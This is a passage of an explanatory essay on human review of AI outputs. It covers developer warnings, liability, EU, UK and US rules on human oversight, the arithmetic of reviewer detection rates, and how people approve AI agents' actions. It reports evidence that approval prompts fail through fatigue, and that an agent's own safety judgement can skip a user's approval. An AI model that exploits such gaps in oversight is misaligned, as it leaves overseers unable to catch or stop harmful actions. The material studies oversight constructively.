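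About 27 per cent of those documents described out-of-scope uses, and roughly half of these mentions concerned critical tasks or systems. Only 14 per cent discussed terms of use, such as licences, laws or policies, though some of the models may have had terms in separate files. Developers in this sample were therefore about twice as likely to advise against a use as to mention a rule that might prevent it. The sample contains only documents that raise ethical issues, so the shares among all models are presumably lower.

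The advice was usually too vague to act on. About 28 per cent of the documents suggested ways for users to reduce risks, but only around a third of those gave a specific step, such as screening the model's inputs and outputs. The rest gave general advice, such as taking "appropriate" measures. Of the documents that discussed risks in a model's behaviour, 75 per cent mentioned them only briefly and 6 per cent reported test results. Gao and colleagues also found the same passages in many documents and concluded that developers were using templates, so Microsoft's reuse of standard paragraphs is evidently common practice.

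Interviews with developers help explain this. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in the United States and the European Union who had documented generative models on open platforms. One had earlier worked on a model that detected empathy in text, and could say fairly exactly what it was for. This developer could not do the same for a language model, and called predicting misuse "a speculative guess". The company's lawyers knew of misuses that the developer had not thought of.

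Several participants doubted that anyone read the warnings. One had documented ethical issues at length but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another asked why anyone would want to share their model's weaknesses. At a third participant's organisation, an ethics team helped write the section on bias and risks, and the developers wrote the rest of the card themselves. A user who wants to know what a warning is based on might get little help from the developers.

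Many of these developers also thought checking was somebody else's job. One saw no need to report bias because the training data was public and other people were probably examining it. Another told users to test the model again in their own application, but tested much more extensively for paying customers, who wanted proof that the model would work in the cases they cared about. Seventeen interviews can't show how common such attitudes are, but they suggest that a warning may appear in a card because nobody has paid for the test that would replace it.

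### Who pays, and who gets the blame

Critics see these terms as a way to move liability from developers to users. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports on OpenAI's October 2025 update, which some lawyers had wrongly celebrated as a ban on legal advice. ChatGPT continued to draft contracts on request. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, said OpenAI meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Oliver Roberts of the firm Holtzman Vogel agreed that the update was a shift in liability but doubted it would be enough to protect OpenAI in court.

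The terms could help a developer in a lawsuit. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg that a malpractice claim requires some kind of agreement to give legal advice, and OpenAI's terms make such an agreement harder to prove. Roberts thought that OpenAI could also countersue a user for breaking the terms. He expected people without lawyers to suffer most, since they would keep asking ChatGPT for help. OpenAI's later change of wording partly addresses this objection, because people who ask about their own case no longer appear to be in breach, but it does not give them anyone to claim against if the answer is wrong.

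OpenAI replied that it had not changed how its models behave. Karan Singhal, who leads its health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice" but would continue to help people understand legal and health information. The company did not answer Bloomberg's question about the intent behind the terms.

A better argument for developers is that the deployer chooses the task, knows the people affected and can hire a reviewer, while a developer often can't predict what people will do with a general-purpose model. Tang and colleagues' interviews support this. It makes sense for a hospital to answer for putting an untested model on a ward. But the developer knows more about how it trained and tested the model, and only the developer can fix a fault for every user at once. A rule that put all the liability on deployers would give developers less reason to look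 for faults.

The argument is also weaker when the developer sells a product for that field. Anthropic's website lists healthcare, financial services and government among the uses it offers Claude for, and Microsoft sells legal software and runs Copilot Health. These companies can reasonably require human review as a condition of sale, but it is harder for them to claim that they didn't foresee the use.

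Within a deployer, the blame may fall on one employee. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and so protect the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to interpret confusing instruments.

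Anthropic's current policy reduces this risk in one respect and may increase it in another. A reviewer must have relevant training or experience and the authority to change the result, so a business can't comply by giving the job to a junior clerk who has to approve everything. But Anthropic doesn't require the business to give the reviewer enough time or access to the original evidence. Suppose a nurse has to approve 200 AI-written triage recommendations in a shift and misses a dangerous one. Because the nurse was qualified and could have changed the recommendation, the nurse "remains responsible" for it under the policy, which doesn't mention the manager who set the workload in that sentence.

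Anthropic can't make a nurse legally liable for an error just by requiring human review in its usage policy. A usage policy governs the relationship between an AI company and its users. The patient is usually not a party to it, so they generally can't enforce the review requirement, and closing the hospital's account doesn't compensate them. Any compensation has to come through the law, which may hold the hospital, the nurse or the developer liable regardless of the policy.

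## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

The most detailed legal description of a human reviewer's job is in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring software. For AI built into products that EU safety law covers, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

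One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and have so far published one standard, on quality management. There is still no official EU standard for human oversight of high-risk systems.

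### Which uses are high-risk

The Act divides duties between deployers and providers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Under *Article 6* (published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside assessment before sale. Many medical devices fall into this group. A system is also normally high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III.

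The list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as *Annex III*, is narrower than the warnings in model cards. In finance, it covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, but not fraud detection. In law, it covers tools that help courts or arbitrators research and apply the law, but not a solicitor's contract-review tool. In policing, it includes lie detectors and tools that assess evidence, predict reoffending or profile suspects. It also covers emergency triage and decisions on public benefits, jobs, school admissions and asylum. Private housing is not listed, so a landlord's screening tool is covered only if it also does something on the list, such as evaluating creditworthiness.

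A provider defines a system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation, so a model card can help determine whether the system is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), however, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

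On that approach, Microsoft's conflicting advice about using Fara1.5-4B in production could matter, because a regulator might ask whether the company had described the model's limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this part of the draft a very significant expansion that could bring chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. The guidelines won't be binding even when final. The Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

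A high-risk use remains high-risk even when a person reviews the output. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement can't change what a system is for. A tool for scoring loan applicants is listed as high-risk even if an officer checks every score.

Article 6 exempts a system from the classification if it has only a minor role, which covers performing narrow procedural tasks, improving work that a person has already finished, looking for patterns in past decisions, and preparing for a later assessment. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate such things as their finances, health or reliability.

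The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly. Software that sorts visa papers into fixed folders could qualify, but not if it labels some of them "less useful". A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions does preparatory work, but one that recommends an outcome does not. The Commission's reading seems stricter than Anthropic's usage policy, which requires no reviewer for internal summaries. If a bank's tool summarises applicants' files in a way that evaluates their finances, it is probably profiling them, even if an officer does the final ranking.

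Under the exemption for patterns in past decisions, software may, for example, flag an old benefits decision as out of line with similar cases, but nobody may rely on the flag to change the decision without "proper human review". The Commission takes this to mean a "meaningful and comprehensive" review. The reviewer must consider the flag together with everything that went into the original decision, and the software must supply information about the discrepancy.

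### What an overseer must be able to do

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
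- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

Magentic-UI's controls would help people stop the system but do much less to help them interpret its output.

The clause on automation bias requires providers only to enable people to "remain aware" of the tendency. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning or an hour of training does that. People can know about automation bias and still have it, but the clause does not require providers to show that overseers resist wrong outputs.

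The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. One of them can be the system's operator, according to a recital (an explanatory passage) that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception may therefore remove the second check in settings where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

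*Article 26* requires a deployer, such as a hospital or bank, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about them. Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match from a biometric search of recorded material.

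Anthropic's usage policy has no equivalent to the "support" requirement in that list. The nurse with 200 triage recommendations to approve might meet every other condition but lack the time to read them. A regulator could say that the hospital had denied the nurse the necessary support, and the hospital could reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. The Act doesn't set a maximum workload, and no regulator can settle the point under Article 26 until the duties apply.

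The logs could help inspectors detect review that is done in name only. If the logs record each reviewer's response, an inspector could see, for example, that an officer had accepted 4,000 scores in a row. But the inspector would also need to know which scores were wrong to work out the officer's detection rate.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Suppose the small lender from the previous section builds its loan agent on Magentic-UI. Microsoft didn't present the system as a tool for judging loan applicants. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. The lender would have to make sure the agent met Article 14 and also assign someone competent to oversee it.

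Microsoft would then no longer be the provider of that system. Normally the original provider must still help the new one. Since the July 2026 amendments, this explicitly includes sharing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But the original provider does not have to do any of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one.

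A restriction that binds nobody under an open-source licence could therefore still have a legal effect in the EU, by releasing the developer from a duty to help. The rule is fair to a developer that never wanted the business, but a lender that ignores the warning may have to test the agent without learning about faults the developer already knows of. It is unclear how firm the warning must be, though Microsoft's flat statement that nobody should use Magentic-UI in high-stakes situations is more likely to qualify than its milder recommendation.

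### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

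An organisation can try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off the computer's output, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA, and OQ wanted to know how the agency had calculated the score.

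Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have serious effects. The dispute was about whether the score was a decision at all, since the bank had the final say on the loan (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges observed that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). They thought there would be a gap in people's legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision.

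After the ruling, credit agencies as well as lenders have to comply with Article 22, as Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The judgment didn't outlaw credit scoring. Michalsons explains that the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed it.

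The judges looked at what lenders did with the score and gave little weight to the formal presence of a banker. That is a better test than checking whether a human has a formal role, and in principle anyone with a lender's records could apply it to a language model's recommendations. But the test measures the score's influence on decisions, not its accuracy. Bankers might follow a score in almost all cases because it is nearly always right, and overruling every tenth score at random would then make their decisions worse, even though the process would be less automated.

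Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, human review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so even a senior officer can't meet this standard if they see only the score.

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus on data protection, which is separate from the one on AI, would loosen Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company could make a solely automated decision that is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made the same decision. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* reports that the EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle and warn that the changes could soften it.

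### The UK's change of default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When organisations judge whether involvement is meaningful, they must consider the extent to which the decision is reached through profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

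Parliament also changed the default for most automated decisions from prohibited to permitted. A British lender can now let software refuse a loan without relying on one of the old exceptions, provided the lender tells the applicant about the decision, lets them make representations and contest it, and offers human intervention. Decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records, are still more tightly restricted.

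Human review has thus moved from before the decision to after it, and happens mainly when someone complains. This saves reviewers from checking thousands of routine approvals, and a complaint gives them a specific reason to look for an error. But it doesn't help people who never suspect the decision was wrong.

### The FDA's test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. Congress exempted certain software that helps health professionals make decisions. It must meet all of these conditions:

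- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

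*Clinical Decision Support Software*, an FDA guidance revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. The FDA expects the developer to describe in plain language the software's purpose, the data it uses, how its logic works, and how well it performed in validation. The professional should also be able to see which facts about the patient led to the recommendation, and whether any data were missing or unusual. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the conditions because the professional wouldn't have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

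The agency became more lenient in 2026 about software that offers one recommendation instead of a list. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

A language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug could qualify if it shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion. The model's written explanation may not be enough by itself, because it may not reflect how the model produced the answer. MAIRA-2 could not qualify if a developer offered it for clinical use, because it analyses X-rays. A radiologist's ability to check the report would not change that.

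Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a human reviews its output, whereas in the US, a professional's ability to review the basis for a recommendation can exempt the software from device regulation, including any requirement to show the FDA that it works before sale. The exemption therefore relies heavily on doctors actually reviewing that basis, which they may be too busy to do. Yet the developer doesn't have to measure how often doctors do so or how often they catch a bad recommendation. The FDA knows how to test this, since it can ask for studies of how clinicians perform with software that remains a device.

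### Federal and state rules on other decisions

The United States has no general federal law requiring private companies to have a person review AI decisions, but older laws still apply to those decisions. For instance, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train the operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies can waive these requirements in some cases.

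California has the most precise state definition of human involvement. Its privacy regulator's rules cover automated technology used in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A loan officer who signs off after reading only the score doesn't meet this definition.

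Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that would have let people appeal adverse decisions in areas such as lending, housing and healthcare, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law still lets people seek meaningful human review after an adverse outcome, but companies have to provide it only as far as is commercially reasonable, which could limit review at companies that make thousands of decisions a day.

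State rules may change again. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Separate rules cover lawyers' duties, AI-written police reports and insurers' decisions on medical care.

### Does any rule test whether review works?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A reviewer might reduce harm by taking over when the system fails or by catching its errors. At best, the person and the system together would do better than either alone. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Most of these laws require only conditions that should make good review possible, not that the review reduce harm.

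| Rule | What it asks about the person | Does it test whether review works? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Can they understand, override and stop the system? | Perhaps, through the word "effectively", but there is no agreed measure |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Do they have competence, training, authority and support? | No |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Do they shape the outcome, or follow the score? | It tests their influence, not their accuracy |
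| UK Act of 2025 | Is their involvement meaningful? | No |
| FDA exemption | Can they independently review the basis of a recommendation? | No, though the FDA can ask for such evidence about devices |
| California's rules | Do they understand the output, consider other information and have authority? | No |
| Colorado's new law | Can someone reconsider an adverse outcome? | No |

Lawmakers have reasonable grounds for not setting a minimum detection rate. A regulator can check a reviewer's training record in an afternoon, but measuring a detection rate requires a set of cases with known answers. A fixed minimum could also backfire, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting almost everything. The right trade-off between missed errors and false rejections also differs between a cancer scan and a credit card application.

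The excuse is weakest where a reviewer's presence relieves a company of other duties, as it can under California's rules, the FDA exemption and Article 22 of the GDPR. Each gives a company a reason to say that its reviewers are really deciding, so it would be fair to ask for some evidence. The AI Act creates less of this incentive because a provider can't avoid the high-risk duties just by adding a reviewer. It also requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and the EU's standards bodies could use that requirement to specify a test.

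## What does a person have to do to assess an AI output?

Neither Microsoft's note on Magentic-UI nor most of the laws explain how to assess an output. In practice, the work has five steps:

1. Separate the output into claims that are each right or wrong.
2. Trace each claim to evidence that didn't come from the model.
3. Look for anything important that the output leaves out.
4. Judge whether the output as a whole fits the case.
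5. Accept it, correct it or reject it.

Suppose a lawyer reads in a model's output that a tenant has 14 days to answer an eviction notice, with a court decision cited as the source. The output contains at least four claims: the decision exists, it sets a 14-day limit, no later court has overruled it, and it covers this kind of tenancy. The lawyer can confirm in a minute that the decision exists. To check the rest, they have to read the decision, search for later cases and look at the lease.

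A model's assurance that its answer is correct isn't evidence unless it leads to a source the reviewer can read. The *Magentic-UI* paper describes a study in which 12 people used the agent for about an hour, and two of them asked it to verify its own work. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway.

Catching an error can depend on whether the reviewer opens the source at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had one AI model check another's briefs on company accounts, after planting a wrong figure in some of the briefs. In the main comparison, the reviewer corrected the figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the mistake. The 16 errors that got through were all in briefs where it never looked up such a line. The result doesn't transfer directly to people, and a figure in a company's accounts is unusually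 easy to compare, whereas a lawyer can open the right judgment and still misread it.

Omissions are harder to find because the output doesn't show what is missing. The reviewer has to read the original material or work from a list of what should be there. One person in the Magentic-UI study saw that the agent had returned five of six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". Leaving one item off a list of a patient's medicines would not be acceptable. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions.

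An output can also pass the first three steps and still mislead. A summary might correctly report a patient's normal blood tests from Monday even though the patient became much worse on Wednesday. Only someone who knows the patient's current condition would see that the summary is misleading.

### Four outputs, four kinds of check

| Output | Claims to check | Evidence outside the model | What may be missing | Judgement about the case |
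|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal citation | The decision exists, supports the point and is still good law | The decision itself and later cases | Decisions that go the other way | Are the facts close enough to the client's? |
| Patient summary | Diagnoses, doses, dates and test results | The medical record and the patient | An allergy or a recent result | Does it fit the patient's condition now? |
| Credit score | The income, debts and payment history behind it | Payslips, bank statements and the credit file | A new job or a debt since repaid | Is the score a fair guide to this applicant? |
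| Face match | Two images show the same person | Evidence of where the person was | Other people who look similar | Is there any reason to suspect them apart from the match? |

A legal citation is the easiest of the four to check because a reviewer can confirm or refute most of its claims in a public source. To check a patient summary for omissions, a reviewer has to read the record, which is much of the work of writing the summary.

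A credit score is a prediction, so a reviewer can't confirm it for one person. If the software gives an applicant a 20 per cent chance of default and the applicant repays, the score may still have been sound. The loan officer can check the facts behind the score, but only the results of many loans will show whether the scores are accurate. Gaube and colleagues separate these two jobs. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, radiologists deal with individual patients while a safety officer monitors the software's performance for drift.

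Comparing the two pictures again does little to confirm a face match, because the software chose the second picture for its resemblance to the first. A detective needs evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a record of where the person was at the time of the crime.

### What the reviewer needs

These steps help only if the person can carry them out. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define effective oversight as oversight that reduces risk, and propose four conditions for it.

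The person needs causal power, meaning that they can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work does not give them this power, and neither does an override that the organisation ignores by default. They also need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. The knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.

Self-control means that the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can work too dull to hold anyone's attention. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. A manager who must both check a hiring tool for unfairness and fill posts with the top-scoring candidates has conflicting aims.

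Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A nurse who must approve 200 triage recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, which may be too little for epistemic access. If so, the nurse would not be fully responsible for a missed error on this account, regardless of Anthropic's usage policy. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their definition as a legal one.

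In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline marks or the system's known weaknesses. The researchers designed the exercise to produce ideas for better software, and didn't measure how many marking errors each approach caught.

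A lack of real choice may also weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and felt they had done less to cause the drone's crash.

Holding reviewers accountable can improve or weaken their oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but that they may let a doubtful output stand if they have to file a report every time they override the system. A hospital could try to avoid this by also asking reviewers to explain some approvals.

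The four conditions deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, since that depends on the setting. A manager can use them to find out why a review process fails, but not to confirm that it works, because the manager could believe that the reviewers met all four and be wrong about what they could spot.

### Microsoft's test of oversight

Goal A5 of Microsoft's 2022 Standard, "Human oversight and control", applies to all the company's AI systems. A team must name the people who will oversee its system and identify what they need to do so. Those needs are much the same as the ones listed in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

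The team must then decide how to evaluate whether those people can do each part of the job "in realistic conditions of system use". It has to choose measures, set criteria for release, run the evaluation on a near-final version and record the results. For a triage tool, realistic conditions would presumably include a full shift, a normal number of patients and errors about as rare as they would be on the ward. If a nurse finds every mistake in ten cases in a quiet room, that is weak evidence that she would find them under those conditions.

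The rule has two large gaps. A team that misses its criteria must consult its reviewers and plan how to manage the problem, but it doesn't automatically have to delay the release. And where a customer such as a hospital is responsible for the oversight, Microsoft only has to give it guidance on how to evaluate that oversight, so the hospital would have to run the test itself.

The Magentic-UI study shows why such a test needs a measure of success. Participants ran three tasks at once, and their checking ranged from reading the code and every screenshot to glancing at the results. The researchers learned how participants checked and what they wanted from the software, but did not report what share of the agent's errors participants caught. Someone would need to know that share before relying on their checking.

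### The arithmetic of review

Three numbers determine how many errors remain after review: the model's error rate (e), the reviewer's detection rate (d) and the false rejection rate (f). Among the outputs that the reviewer accepts, the share that is wrong is:

e(1−d) / [e(1−d) + (1−e)(1−f)]

The top line counts wrong outputs that get through, and the bottom line counts everything that gets through. Here are two invented cases, each with 1,000 outputs:

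| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 1% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 30% |
| False rejection rate (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors stopped | 30 | 3 |
| Errors accepted | 20 | 7 |
| Correct outputs rejected | about 48 | about 50 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | about 2.2% | about 0.7% |

Review reduces the error share from 5 to 2.2 per cent with the weaker model, but only from 1 to 0.7 per cent with the stronger one. With the stronger model, the reviewer also rejects more than 16 correct outputs for every error they stop.

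Suppose each review takes two minutes and each rejected output takes 20 minutes to redo. Stopping one error then takes about two hours of work with the weaker model and about 17 hours with the stronger one. Spending 17 hours is easily justified to prevent a missed cancer, but not to correct a date in an internal memo.

Review helps only if the detection rate is higher than the false rejection rate. A reviewer who rejected 5 per cent of outputs at random would stop 5 per cent of the errors and 5 per cent of the correct outputs, leaving the share of errors among the accepted outputs unchanged. An organisation therefore can't show that its reviewers are useful by citing their rejection rate.

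The formula treats all errors as equally serious, so a reviewer who catches spelling mistakes but misses wrong doses could still score well. It also leaves out what happens after a reviewer rejects an output, such as when a doctor replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong one. To find the detection rate, somebody has to audit accepted outputs as well as rejected ones, because the accepted outputs contain the errors the reviewer missed.

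### When checking costs more than doing the work

A person who starts with a model's draft spends time getting and reviewing it, and still has to do the task if the draft isn't good enough. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated these times for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. On average, experts reported needing 404 minutes to do a task unaided, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a deliverable. At least 27 per cent of drafts (109 divided by 404) therefore had to be good enough just to make up for the time spent on review.

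Graders preferred the draft from GPT-4o, already an old model at the time, to the expert's work only 12.5 per cent of the time. Trying GPT-4o first would have taken the expert about 464 minutes, an hour longer than working alone. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft 39 per cent of the time, and an expert who tried it first would have finished about 1.12 times as fast as one working alone.

These estimates are probably too pessimistic about the models. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the expert would discard any draft that wasn't better than their own work and start again, but many drafts needed only a correction. Current models are also much better. But Lijo points out that if an expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing each output, even a perfect, instant model could make the work only about 3.7 times as fast. To save more time, the expert must review faster or skip some reviews.

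However, the calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every unsatisfactory draft. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be disproportionately high in some fields.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how long it takes compared with the original task. Confirming that a court decision exists is much quicker than finding a suitable one, but checking that a summary of a 300-page medical record omits nothing may take as long as writing it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this comparison in a mathematical model of office work. Early checks catch obvious errors with little effort, while deeper ones, such as recalculating a result or consulting an expert, take more and more effort.

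Lijo derives a threshold error rate above which checking a model's output is worthwhile. It is the average time it takes to find an error, divided by the time saved by catching one (the time to deal with it later minus the time to repair it now). If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent.

Above the threshold, a reviewer who follows this logic spends less time checking as the model improves and lets through about the same share of errors. A better model then makes the work faster but no more accurate. This result assumes, among other simplifications, that each draft has at most one error that matters and that steady searching will eventually find it.

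The bigger difficulty is that the reviewer may not be the person harmed by the error. Suppose a loan officer expects to lose only 20 minutes to a wrongful refusal, spent answering a complaint. By the same formula, checking is worth the officer's time only if the model is wrong in more than 5 in 10 cases. The applicant, who loses the loan, would want far more checking.

Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about employers and staff. An employee with no automation bias can still rationally accept AI work unchecked, even when this harms the institution. In their model, a small difference in checking ability can also move someone from careful review to none. Training that addresses only automation bias would miss this problem, because the employee may fully understand the risk.

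### Approving an agent's actions

Unlike a wrong summary, which does no harm until someone relies on it, a payment takes effect as soon as an agent makes it, so the reviewer has to decide whether to approve it before seeing the result. They need to know what the action will do, whether it has the right target, whether it is within what they asked for, and whether anyone could undo it.

Microsoft trained Fara-7B to stop at what it calls "critical points", such as entering personal information, signing in to an account, sending an email or completing a purchase. The agent does as much as it can before stopping, so if the user asks for running shoes, it finds them and puts them in the basket but doesn't buy them.

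Magentic-UI's developers instead label each type of action by whether it is irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be harmless or might submit a form, so a language model judges whether to ask the user. If that model wrongly judges a click to be safe, the user gets no chance to stop it.

A user can also approve the right action with the wrong contents. Suppose an agent fills in a benefits application with last year's income and asks permission to submit it. The user wants to apply, so they click "approve", and the agent submits the wrong figure. To catch the error, they would have to apply the five steps to the form's contents as well.

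Frequent approval requests make careful review harder. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to approve payments but thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a basket. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The best field data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests for individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. Plans may be easier to judge because each describes the whole task and people see fewer of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

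A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either, since most of the commands were probably safe. Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 paid testers stopped it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have had less reason to care. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, though it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

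As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving actions to watching for problems. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

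Watching an agent and interrupting it suits work that people can undo, as programmers often can. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its developer interface were irreversible, but nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering. If an agent emails a patient's record to the wrong address, interrupting it doesn't help, so someone has to check the address before the email is sent.

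## How often do people catch AI errors in experiments?

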